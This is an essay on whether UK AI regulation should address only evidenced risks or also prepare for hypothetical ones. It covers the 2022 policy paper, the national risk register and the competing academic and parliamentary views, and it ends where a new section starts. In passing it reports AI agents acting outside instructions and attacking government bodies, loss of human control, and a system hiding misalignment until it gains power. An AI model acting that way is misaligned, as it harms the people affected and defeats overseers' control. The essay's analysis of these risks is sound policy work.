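# Should the UK regulate only real and identifiable AI risks, or also prepare for hypothetical long-term ones?

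## Where the contrast between real and hypothetical AI risks comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do damage today, for instance when a scoring system treats one group of people unfairly. It may later do far greater damage in ways nobody has yet seen. In Britain, the argument over how much weight regulators should give to each kind of danger goes back to *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (CP 728), a policy paper of 18 July 2022 from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The department said it would ask regulators to focus on applications that lead to "real, identifiable, unacceptable levels of risk". It did not want them to impose controls on "uses of AI that pose low or hypothetical risk", because such controls might stifle innovation.

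"Real and identifiable risk" is a convenient paraphrase of this policy, but it omits the word "unacceptable". A regulator who found such a risk still had to judge whether it was bad enough to act on. The executive summary has a looser version of the instruction, that regulators should focus on "high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks".

Under the instruction, regulators were to focus on a use of AI only if its risk was real, identifiable and unacceptable, and to leave it alone if its risk was either low or hypothetical. "Low" is the opposite of "unacceptable" and "hypothetical" is the opposite of "real", but "identifiable" has no opposite in the sentence. The department defined none of these words.

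The word "hypothetical" matters most for rare but very large dangers. Officials who assess risks normally combine how likely an event is with how much harm it would do. A one-in-a-hundred chance of 10,000 deaths is therefore not a low risk, because it amounts to 100 expected deaths, ten times as many as an event that is certain to kill ten people. So the word "low" alone would not have stopped a regulator from addressing an unlikely catastrophe, but "hypothetical" could. It could mean only imagined dangers for which no evidence exists, or every danger that has not yet hurt anyone, however strong the indirect evidence. The policy looks sensible on the first, narrow reading, but anyone who takes large dangers seriously would find it reckless on the second, wider one. The rest of the paper leans towards the wider reading without settling the matter. It says that regulators should assess the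 "actual impact" of AI on people in a particular setting, and that safety requirements should stay in line with "actual risk".

### Existing regulators, and principles without legal force

The instruction went to existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office for data protection, Ofcom for communications and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency for medical devices. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport proposed neither a new regulator nor a new law. It drafted six principles, covering safe use, technical security, transparency, fairness, legal responsibility and redress. Each regulator would decide what the principles meant in its own field and whether firms had to show that they were following them. The department gave the principles no statutory force so that ministers could revise them quickly, and it wanted regulators to try guidance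 and voluntary measures first. It did not rule out legislation, but it expected to seek new powers only "by exception", where nothing else could deal with a high-impact risk.

Officials chose this arrangement partly because they expected AI and its risks to change. The European Union was then drafting an AI law around a fairly fixed definition of AI. The British department objected that a fixed definition would not suit a changing technology, that a central list of risks would soon be out of date, and that sector regulators were best placed to notice new dangers in their own domains.

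The arrangement had a gap, though, because the department wanted to regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself. This gap has little to do with the word "hypothetical". A bank that scores borrowers has a regulator, and so has a firm that sells software for reading medical scans. A company that trains a general-purpose model has to obey data protection law, but it belongs to no sector, so no regulator is specifically responsible for a danger that arises during training or that enters every sector at once with the finished model. The paper, published four months before the release of ChatGPT, does discuss large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Its worked example is a start-up that builds a customer-service product on such a model and hopes to sell legal, financial and perhaps medical advice. The concerns it lists about the models themselves are privacy, harmful output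 and copied bias. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who had chaired the House of Lords committee on AI, attacked the gap in 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, quotes his prediction of "toothless exhortation" by sector regulators and no regulation of AI development where no regulator existed.

The department also looked ahead, listing "future risks" from the widespread use of AI "that we need to prepare for" among the shortcomings of existing law. Its examples were modest: decisions that nobody can explain, developers with too little incentive to make systems safe and robust, unclear responsibilities, and deepfakes that distort public debate. It also promised to consider a function for horizon scanning, the organised search for early signs of change, that would cover "both immediate and long-term risks". On the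 same day, Dorries (2022) promised in *AI*, her written statement to the Commons, to take proportionate steps against "existing risks" and to be ready to identify and reduce new ones "as they emerge".

Under these passages, regulators may impose controls where a danger has already appeared, and government should watch for other dangers. The disagreement since then has largely been about what preparation may include. Almost nobody objects to monitoring, but it is harder to settle whether the state may place binding duties on companies while a danger is still only inferred.

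The contrast is older than the paper. Ritchie and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI describe two parallel conversations from the mid-2010s onwards. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of machines that could end human civilisation, while parliamentary committees worried about biased algorithms and social media. In 2018 the Lords committee contrasted the two, saying that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" and that the real risks were more mundane, though still pressing. With its 2022 phrase, the department turned that judgment into an instruction to regulators.

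### Four questions inside one contrast

The contrast between "real" and "hypothetical" AI risks combines at least four separate questions, although the words suggest a single division between established and speculative dangers.

One source of the contrast is when the harm would occur. Distance in time is easy to confuse with lack of evidence, but a harm's timing doesn't determine how strong the evidence for it is. Much of the damage from climate change lies decades ahead, yet nobody in government calls it hypothetical. Britain has never had a failure of its whole national electricity grid, but one could happen tonight, and the government plans for it.

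The contrast also depends on whether anyone has observed the harm. The strongest evidence is documented injuries, followed by near misses, and then tests in which a system did something dangerous under controlled conditions. Trends that point towards a danger are weaker evidence, and arguments that it is possible are weaker still. The 2022 wording divides this range into two categories without specifying where the line falls.

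How likely a harm is differs from whether it has already occurred, since a harm that nobody has seen may be likely and one with a long record may be rare. Any estimate of probability also depends on the period it covers. A danger with a steady one per cent chance of occurring each year has about a 5 per cent chance of occurring at least once over five years and about a 26 per cent chance over thirty. An official who looks five years ahead and one who looks thirty years ahead can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the risk is small.

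The last question is whether anyone can name a mechanism, a victim and a responsible party. Regulators and courts rely heavily on all three. They need to know how a harm comes about before they can write a rule against it, who suffers it before they can hear a complaint, and who causes it before they can enforce anything. One of the six principles of 2022 was that liability for what AI does must always rest with an "identified or identifiable legal person". That rule is sound for a faulty product but helps less with harms that thousands of people cause together without any of them breaking the law.

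Five cases show how far the questions diverge. The entries are judgments as things stood in December 2026.

| Case | When does the harm fall? | Has anyone observed it? | How probable is it? | Mechanism, victim, responsible party? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biased benefit-fraud score | Now | Yes | Near certain where the data carry the bias | All three: skewed data, wrongly flagged claimants, the office that runs the score |
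| AI help with a biological attack | At any time, suddenly | Not as an attack; tests give indirect evidence | Low in any one year, and disputed | Mechanism and attacker, yes; victims not in advance; the developer's share is disputed |
| An AI agent acting outside its instructions | Now | Yes | High for small incidents, unknown for grave ones | Victim, yes; mechanism in part; developer and user can each point to the other |
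| Mass job loss | Over years | Not on a mass scale | Disputed | Mechanism, yes; victims afterwards; no single responsible party |
| Gradual loss of human control | Over years or decades, possibly sooner | No, though some early steps are visible | Deeply disputed | Mechanism contested; everyone a victim; no single responsible party |

The biased score is the sort of risk the 2022 paper was meant to address. A benefits office uses software to choose which claims its investigators should check, and the software picks out some groups more often than their conduct warrants. The harm is current, statistics can reveal it, and the office responsible can be identified. Even when a risk is this real and identifiable, though, regulators may have limited power to remedy it. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport noted in the paper that the Information Commissioner's Office can fine those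 who break data protection law, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission cannot fine those who break equality law.

A gradual loss of human control, by contrast, is at or near the hypothetical end on every question in the table. In this scenario, people and institutions hand more and more decisions to AI systems, or the systems improve themselves faster than anyone can follow, until nobody can take the decisions back. No one has seen this happen, and informed people disagree enormously about how likely it is. There may also be no moment when a particular company does something specific that is forbidden.

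The contrast of 2022 works tolerably for these two cases. It works badly for the three between them.

A biological attack aided by AI could come next month, so it isn't usefully described as a long-term risk. The mechanism is clear, since a model could give an attacker knowledge or designs that he lacked, and the attacker would be the culprit under criminal law. No such attack has been observed, so the evidence comes from tests. In May 2024, for example, the government's testing institute found expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology in several language models. A regulator who waits for observed harm would act only after an attack. A sceptic can fairly reply that showing knowledge in a test is a long way from producing a working weapon. They disagree about how good the indirect evidence is, and calling the risk "hypothetical" doesn't help to settle that.

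AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own, for instance by running programs or using websites. In July 2022, an agent that broke into a government computer without instructions to do so would have been a fair example of a hypothetical risk. In October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described growing reports of agents from American laboratories that had behaved unpredictably and attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Press reports do not settle why an agent acted as it did, but they are enough to treat the risk as observed. They are less useful for deciding who is responsible, an issue on which Ritchie and colleagues had already called for an updated legal framework for agents.

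The cause of an observed harm can also be unknown for more ordinary reasons. After an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in the autumn of 2026, the prime minister thought its speed and nature pointed to AI tools. Investigators were still looking for the cause, so the connection with AI was only an inference at that point.

The difficulty with mass job loss lies almost wholly in the last column. Employers replace staff to save money, each decision is lawful, and the people who lose their work can say what happened to them. Yet no regulator is responsible for preventing this, and none could name an offender. If the losses came, they would be as real as anything in the 2022 paper, but its method would still miss them, because it starts with a risky application and then looks for the body that oversees it. Ritchie and colleagues expect regulators to have a limited, though important,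 role if AI badly disrupts the labour market. Most of the response would fall to other arms of government.

### Terms, and the government's scale of harm

Writers in this debate use several terms loosely. Here, *real and identifiable risk* is shorthand for the 2022 formula, a danger shown by evidence in a particular use of AI. *Present harm* is damage that AI is already doing to people, such as biased decisions, fraud or abuse images. A *hypothetical risk* is a danger that people infer from arguments, trends or tests and that has not yet caused the harm they infer. The term applies whether the inference is strong or weak. A *long-term risk* is one whose main harm would come years or decades ahead. It need not be hypothetical. The biological attack is an example of a hypothetical risk that could cause harm sooner.

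*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot correct or stop them, which may happen suddenly or gradually. *Proportionality*, a word that appears throughout the 2022 paper, means that the burden of a rule should match the size of the risk it addresses.

For the size of a disaster the government has its own scale. The National Risk Register is the published version of a confidential assessment of the most serious risks to the country. In the 2023 edition the UK Government gave example figures for five bands of impact:

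| Score | Label | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

The small overlaps between the casualty bands are in the original. "Casualties" includes illness, injury and effects on mental health. Assessors weigh more than deaths, casualties and money. They score seven dimensions, including essential services, security and the environment, and combine the results into one number. A *catastrophic risk* is roughly one at the level of the bottom row. The UK Government's *UK National Risk Register 2025* (2025) repeats these figures, and its *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) uses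 the same five labels. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out on 14 July of that year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the new register's "moderate" band as up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions, the same as in 2023.

In 2023 only five risks reached the top band: a pandemic, a failure of the national electricity transmission system, a large chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, a civil nuclear accident, and a release of radiation from a site abroad. Apart from the pandemic, Britain had not suffered any of them on that scale. The register uses reasonable worst-case scenarios, meaning the worst plausible version of each event after officials exclude highly unlikely variations. By the definition above, much of the register consists of hypothetical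 risks, and civil servants routinely prepare for them, so the British state does not treat "hypothetical" as a sufficient reason to do nothing. This does not show that regulators should impose rules on AI companies in advance, because stockpiles and rescue plans put little burden on private firms, and the estimate for a grid failure rests on decades of engineering data.

The register's assessors estimate the chance that a malicious event, such as a terrorist attack, will happen at least once in the next two years. For other events, they use five years. A chance of only 25 per cent is enough for the top likelihood score. The steady one-per-cent danger described earlier scores 3 out of 5 over five years, but would score 5 if assessors used thirty.

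This method suits slow-moving dangers poorly, so the government separates *acute* risks, sudden events that may call for an emergency response, from *chronic* ones, which gradually weaken the economy, security or way of life. It classes AI as a chronic risk. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks under seven themes and relies less on probabilities than on thinking through possible futures. Officials apply "chronic" to damage already under way, such as antibiotic-resistant infections, so it does not mean the same as "long-term". The label does not limit AI to slow harms either. Since the 2026 edition, assessors of acute risks such as cyber attacks have also had to show how AI interacts with them. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), a written answer from a Cabinet Office minister, adds that a separate AI risk register, kept by the Department for Science,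 Innovation and Technology, includes loss-of-control scenarios.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The official scale does not separate such risks from much smaller disasters, because its top band is open-ended. An accident with 1,100 deaths and human extinction would both score 5. Each band for deaths is about five times as high as the one below, so the scale would need seven more bands to cover the whole UK population. People who speak of "catastrophic AI risk" may mean a bad industrial accident or human extinction, and the two call for very different arguments about how much precaution is justified.

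### From the 2022 paper to Andy Burnham's government

Five prime ministers have held office since the paper appeared. The main dates are these.

- **July 2022.** The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport publishes CP 728 in the last weeks of Boris Johnson's government. Liz Truss succeeds Johnson and lasts 49 days. Rishi Sunak takes over in October, shortly before OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

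- **March 2023.** The promised white paper follows, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). It reduces the six principles to five and again gives them no statutory force, although the department expects to place a duty on regulators later to have "due regard" to them, if experience shows a need. It also proposes central functions for monitoring risk and scanning the horizon. Ministers judge it "premature" to regulate the large general-purpose models behind ChatGPT. In the same month an open letter calls for a six-month pause in training systems larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

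- **November 2023.** Sunak holds the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The declaration has 29 signatories, among them the United States, China and the European Union, and refers to particular risks from frontier AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology. At the same time the government founds the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), to test frontier models. AISI is not a regulator and cannot order a company to do anything. Sunak says that companies should not mark "their own homework", but also that Britain will not "rush to regulate".

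- **February 2024.** In its response to the white paper consultation, the government accepts for the first time that highly capable general-purpose systems may need binding rules. It expects every country to want "targeted mandatory interventions" in time. This falls short of a commitment to legislate, and ministers maintain that the sector-based approach is enough for now.

- **July 2024.** Labour wins the general election on a manifesto that promises "binding regulation on the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. The King's Speech repeats the aim in softer terms, as an intention to establish "appropriate legislation", and no AI bill accompanies it.

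- **2025.** The bill does not come. Ritchie and colleagues, who finished their history in July of that year, suggest one possible reason: ministers feared that internationally mobile companies, American ones above all, would invest elsewhere.

- **July 2026.** Burnham replaces Keir Starmer as prime minister on the 20th, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Andy Burnham becomes UK's next prime minister* (2026). Pressure for a law on frontier AI grows in the autumn, but his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declines to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese reports.

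- **30 November 2026.** Burnham tells the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), includes a Cabinet committee on AI under his own chairmanship and a plan to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. His warning rests partly on a letter from AISI, which he reads to the committee in the transcript published by Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. AI companies, the institute writes, already use AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this speeds up development. Whether AI could go on to build more capable AI with no human involvement at all is, in the institute's words, "highly uncertain".

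## The case for regulating only harms backed by evidence

A person can take disasters seriously and still want regulators to act only on demonstrated harms. Supporters of this approach argue that a rule imposes burdens from the day it takes effect, and that one written for a danger nobody has seen will often target the wrong problem. How dangerous an AI system is depends on where people use it, and sector regulators know those settings best. Any list of dangerous uses soon goes out of date. They conclude that rules should follow evidence of harm, and that until the evidence arrives the state should monitor the risks, strengthen its defences and otherwise leave people alone.

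The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) comes closest to this view in Parliament, although the committee disagrees with it on one important point. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give the fullest academic version in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, arguing that it will change a great deal but that societies can govern it by familiar means.

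The case rests on proportionality. A rule is worth having if the loss it can be expected to prevent each year is greater than its annual cost. The expected loss prevented is the annual probability of a disaster, multiplied by the loss it would cause and the fraction of the risk the rule removes. For example, suppose a hypothetical disaster would cause a loss of £50 billion, and a rule costing £50 million a year would remove a fifth of the risk. The rule breaks even if the annual probability of the disaster is 0.5 per cent. At 1 per cent, the expected benefit is twice the cost, and at 0.01 per cent it is only 2p for every £1 spent. Those who would wait for evidence say that the cost is certain, the probability is unknown, and rules usually remove less of the risk than legislators think.

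### What a rule costs

Most of the British evidence on cost is testimony. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, the Conservative peer who chaired the Communications and Digital Committee, told the Lords on 21 November 2024 that the European Union's approach had given some investors "pause for thought" (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). Mind Foundry, a software firm, had warned her committee that "ill-conceived and strict regulation" would hamper opportunities. Both statements may well be true, but neither includes a figure, and investors and software firms have an interest in how strictly AI is regulated.

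When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a supplier would spend about €6,000 to €7,000 to make an average high-risk system, worth €170,000, comply with the law. Verification might add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to roughly 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. The Commission wanted the law to pass, and it made these estimates before any firm had complied with it.

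Evidence of measured effects has to come from data protection law. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation drove out about a third of the available apps and halved launches of new ones. An effect that large suggests that compliance can be much more than paperwork. But the regulation covers almost every business that handles personal data, and the result leaves out any gains in privacy, so it is a poor guide to how much a safety law would burden the few companies that train frontier models.

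A lack of rules can also slow adoption. Zoë Webster of BT told the Lords committee that her company might be liable for faults in a model when it had "no idea what data it was trained on", and that this kind of uncertainty was holding back adoption. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with people from industry, universities and campaign groups, argues that well-designed regulation can speed adoption by raising public trust. Nobody has quantified this benefit either.

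A defender of waiting can answer that guidance and clear liability would give firms certainty without restricting them, and that any safety rules should bind only the largest developers. Stowell asked for that limit, arguing that a low threshold would catch too many businesses and curb innovation. The institute would exempt developers with few resources for a similar reason. Limiting the rules in this way is sensible, but it weakens the original complaint because C shrinks as the law covers fewer firms.

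Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". In their experience, many of the scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024 were motivated more by this principle than by money. One objection is that the people who would bear a risk also deserve a justification for being exposed to it. Someone who lives beside a chemical works, for example, can demand inspections without first proving that an explosion is likely. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept such inspections, since they favour making developers more transparent. Their principle is strongest against licences and bans, which stop people from doing things that may turn out to be harmless.

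### Rules for dangers nobody has seen

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee began with two examples from road safety to show that law can come too early or too late. The "Red Flag Act" of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of the new motor cars with a flag, and it "did not age well". Seat belts existed from 1885, but drivers did not have to wear them until 1983.

Parliament passed the 1865 red flag act for steam engines, twenty years before the petrol car, so the act shows how a rule can stay in force after it stops suiting the vehicles on the road. The modern three-point seat belt dates only from 1959, and by the time Britain made drivers wear belts in 1983, the Australian state of Victoria had required it for twelve years. Britain was slow because it was reluctant to act on evidence it already had. The red flag act is an argument for rules that ministers can revise, and the seat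 belt is an argument for faster action on known harms. Neither is much evidence for or against laws on dangers that nobody has yet seen.

Kapoor and Narayanan offer closer parallels in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made any distribution of bomb-making instructions online a crime. Congress eventually passed a narrower version, which covered people who knowingly helped a crime. The American government also restricted exports of encryption software, for fear that it would shield criminals, and proposed that all such software have a back door for the state. Courts and officials later undid most of this, and encryption became the foundation of online banking. Had the restrictions lasted,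 they would have weakened the defences of the public they were meant to protect, so r, in the terms used above, can be negative.

These parallels are imperfect because governments could reverse their mistakes in those cases. Google DeepMind told the Lords committee that once a developer has openly released a model, the spread of its capabilities is "irreversible". Waiting also makes the eventual law harder to write. Rachel Coldicutt of Careful Industries, who was just as worried about hasty rules, told the committee that legislation after the fact can take years and has to unpick entrenched business models, and gave the Online Safety Act as an example.

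Kapoor and Narayanan reply that limits on release achieve very little. Openly available models trail the best closed ones by months, so a dangerous capability will spread anyway. They would rather spend the time and money on finding flaws in hospital networks and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The strength of their reply depends on how quickly anyone can do those things. A few months would be enough to repair some software, but not to rebuild a health service's computer systems.

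### Sector regulators, and lists that age

How much harm an AI system can do depends heavily on what people use it for. Narayanan and Kapoor object even to calling whole fields such as insurance or hiring "high-risk". An insurer may use AI to turn scanned forms into text or to decide who gets a payout, and those two tasks may differ in risk far more than insurance and hiring do. Viscount Camrose, who had been AI minister under Rishi Sunak, argued in the 2024 debate recorded in Hansard that existing regulators should do most of the regulating because AI works so differently from one sector to the next.

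Many regulators were not equipped to oversee AI. When the committee asked ten of them about their staff, Ofcom had 60 data scientists and machine-learning experts. The medicines regulator had one and a half posts for AI governance, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission had no AI governance specialists or data scientists. According to the Tony Blair Institute, by September 2024 the government had set aside £10 million to improve regulators' capabilities, compared with £400 million for AISI until the end of the decade. The institute also said that some uses of AI, such as educational technology, had no regulator.

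Supporters of the sector approach say it needs proper funding. The committee wanted the main regulators to have standard powers to gather information and carry out technical audits, backed by real penalties. Those powers would address the regulators' weakness but only part of the gap left in 2022, because the companies that train general-purpose models still belong to no sector. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably warn against making developers responsible for every later use of a model, because developers cannot foresee them all. But a duty to disclose how they tested a model would not require that foresight.

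Detailed AI laws can quickly become outdated, but broader ones may last. The EU began work on its AI law in 2019, and a lawyer told the committee that it would not take effect until around 2025. ChatGPT was released in between. Camrose warned of "early obsolescence", much as the department had in 2022. But the committee also heard that Britain's health and safety laws have proved remarkably durable. They impose broad duties and leave the detail to others. The Tony Blair Institute's paper recommends the same approach for frontier AI, with a short act that leaves thresholds and test methods to expert bodies that can update them.

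The act would still be somewhat rigid, because Parliament would have to say whom it covers, and "frontier AI" is a poorly defined term, according to the institute's own paper. Even so, the fact that lists go out of date is a weak reason to avoid legislation, since Parliament could leave lists out of the act.

### The Lords committee's case for rebalancing

By early 2024, after hearing 41 expert witnesses and reading more than 900 pages of written evidence, the committee thought that ministers had moved away from the balance they had promised. Its timeline of 2023 began in April, when the government announced £100 million for a taskforce to build national capability and encourage safe models. In July the government disbanded the AI Council, whose job included promoting the use of AI in business, and in September it disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.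 By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, and its work on adoption and national capability had moved back to the department.

Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told the committee that the government had "pivoted" into a "tunnel of safety and security risks". The Open Data Institute thought that big technology companies had largely shaped the agenda of the Bletchley summit. But Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said the work was still balanced and only the rhetoric had changed. The committee noted several projects that supported her view, including a £400,000 competition to reduce bias in AI, though this was a thousandth of the AI Safety Institute's planned budget. Ian Hogarth, who had led the taskforce, defended the order of priorities, saying the security problem was urgent and the opportunities could follow.

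The peers agreed with Hall. They concluded that ministers were concentrating too much on "a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety", and they wanted a more positive vision and more money for responsible innovation. They also argued that a country without a thriving AI industry and strong universities won't keep the experts it needs to test other people's models for safety. They thought existential risk was very unlikely within ten years. They accepted a duty to monitor "all eventualities", but said this must not distract ministers from opportunities and from "more limited immediate risks".

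The committee cited thin evidence for the claim that existential risk was drawing effort away from immediate dangers: a City lawyer and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. The slow start of the central teams that were supposed to help regulators was firmer support. These teams had 23 staff, and in November 2023 the regulators who gave evidence did not seem to know what was happening with them. The committee attributed the delay to "prioritisation choices", but did not show that safety work had taken the money or the people.

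The committee opposed extensive legislation aimed only at language models, because the technology was too new and the risk of stifling innovation too great, but it supported some early regulation. It found that there were no agreed warning signs for a catastrophe, and thought it "naïve" to rely on voluntary promises from a few firms. It called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk, high-impact models, which would apply before anyone had been hurt.

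Lord Vallance of Balham, Labour's science minister, replied for the new government in the debate of November 2024. He accepted the sector argument for ordinary uses of AI, which existing regulators would oversee without new rules. For the few companies with the most advanced models, he repeated his party's promise of binding requirements, aimed at systems "that are coming tomorrow, not the ones we have today", according to Hansard. This is nearly the opposite of waiting for evidence. When peers asked about compulsory tests, however, he said the voluntary model was "the correct one", and he did not explain how that fitted with binding requirements. On extinction, he quoted scientists who flatly disagreed with one another and pointed to a central team that would monitor the risks.

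Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer who joined the committee after it finished the report, agreed that a catastrophe was not imminent but said that the risk of one still needed "a regulatory response", as in medicine and defence. Stowell closed the debate with a plea not to rush.

### Resilience when nobody knows the odds

The committee treated existential risk as improbable, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate its probability. An insurer can estimate the probability of a car accident from millions of past cases, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters have no past cases or exact model for an AI catastrophe, so they rely on personal judgment, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If the probability could be a hundred times larger or smaller, the result of the proportionality calculation depends on the forecaster's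 judgment.

Narayanan and Kapoor also define "speculative", whereas the 2022 policy paper left "hypothetical" undefined. They call a risk speculative if we do not know whether the true risk is zero and more research could tell us. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the matter. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because observation now cannot reveal what leaders will do. Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, as speculative. They expect organisations to try out any system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that took its orders too literally would fail early. They accept that a system might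 behave well until it has power, and they regard such deception as an engineering problem.

The asteroid example supports this case less than those who use it suggest. Nobody thought space agencies should put off all planning until they were sure of an impact. When a danger is speculative in this sense, it makes sense to investigate further, and how much to prepare in the meantime depends on how soon the investigation will give an answer. Not knowing the probability of a danger also doesn't show that the probability is low.

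Narayanan and Kapoor recommend choosing policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI is right. This approach doesn't require calculating the risk or assuming it is small. They call it resilience, meaning steps taken before harm occurs that make it less likely or limit the damage. Phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords, is an example. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it comes from a marketing department or a thief, so controls on the model either block honest work or fail. Mail filters and safer browsers work against fraud written by humans or machines. Similarly, a model that refuses to look for software flaws is less useful to defenders who want to repair them, while determined attackers train their own models.

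Their list of measures that help in any future includes early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory incident reporting and transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems. Several of these would legally bind companies before a catastrophe. They reject nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands by requiring licences or banning open models. They admit that this is a gamble in one respect, because open models spread the means of defence if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They advise governments to promote openness cautiously and be ready to change course.

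Advocates of resilience concede in the 2026 essay that governments have put too little into it, because it requires many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate. They count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but a hospital that has to pay for new defences against those companies' products may disagree.

### What changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their framework but qualified parts of it. In 2025 they argued that AI tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders. A year later they wrote that AI might again upset the balance between attack and defence, that the change would not be smooth by default, and that schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk. They had told governments to reject nonproliferation, but now conceded that restricted access to advanced systems "might be helpful in the short run". They also placed voluntary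 pre-release tests low on their scale of extraordinary measures, because such tests can give defenders time.

Their new standard for precaution requires a stronger case for a measure if it restricts people because of harms that have not yet occurred, burdens firms that did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. They were answering the American journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted much of their economics in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) but thought that AI produces dangers unknown even to its developers, and that governments may need to keep some products off the market.

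In July, Narayanan told a conference of machine-learning researchers that the normal-technology view is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). He took that prospect seriously but was not "losing sleep over it". The condition matters for policy, given what AISI wrote to the prime minister in November about AI's part in building new models. A government that adopts the normal-technology view therefore needs a way to notice if it stops being true, and a few companies hold much of the relevant information.

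*AI Is Not Normal Technology* calls the picture of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong", but accepts that the policy conclusions drawn from it may be correct. It argues that if AI is extraordinary, it is even more dangerous for a country to slow its own defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

### Evidence as something to produce

How well a policy of following the evidence works depends on what counts as evidence. In medicine, the word often means randomised trials. Because the science of testing AI models is immature, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines evidence more broadly, as systematic analysis that includes emerging research and the wider setting in which people use the technology. Under that definition, laboratory tests and near misses count, so a regulator can act before anyone is harmed.

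The source of the evidence also matters. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the sources that people cite to American regulators, distinguishes issue advocates, who use evidence to narrow the choice to the policy they favour, from honest brokers, who widen the range of options. A firm that opposes a rule can demand proof of harm while holding most of the relevant data.

*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), which Narayanan also signed, argues that producing evidence is a task for policy. Where experts disagree about a risk, it says governments should speed up research rather than shelve the subject. Stanford HAI's summary of the paper, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, adds that governments should help scientists form a consensus, including on what remains uncertain. Critics reply,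 in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) and elsewhere, that a high bar for proof can itself become a way to delay.

The demand for evidence therefore leads to some regulation in advance. If developers hold the facts about frontier models and would rather not share them, a government can get them only by compulsion. A law requiring companies to report incidents and disclose their tests would be consistent with everything Narayanan, Kapoor and the *Science* paper recommend. Requiring a licence to train or release a model would need much more evidence, and on this view the government would look for it in those reports and disclosures.

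## The case for putting present harms first

Civil society groups, trade unions and many AI ethics researchers also want regulators to follow the evidence, but they think Britain already has plenty of it and too few rules. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they distrust policy based on speculation about catastrophe, though they want the state to do more in the meantime. In their view, AI is already hurting identifiable people through benefit checks, police searches, decisions about jobs and fake nude photographs, and ministers who wait for more proof are neglecting them.

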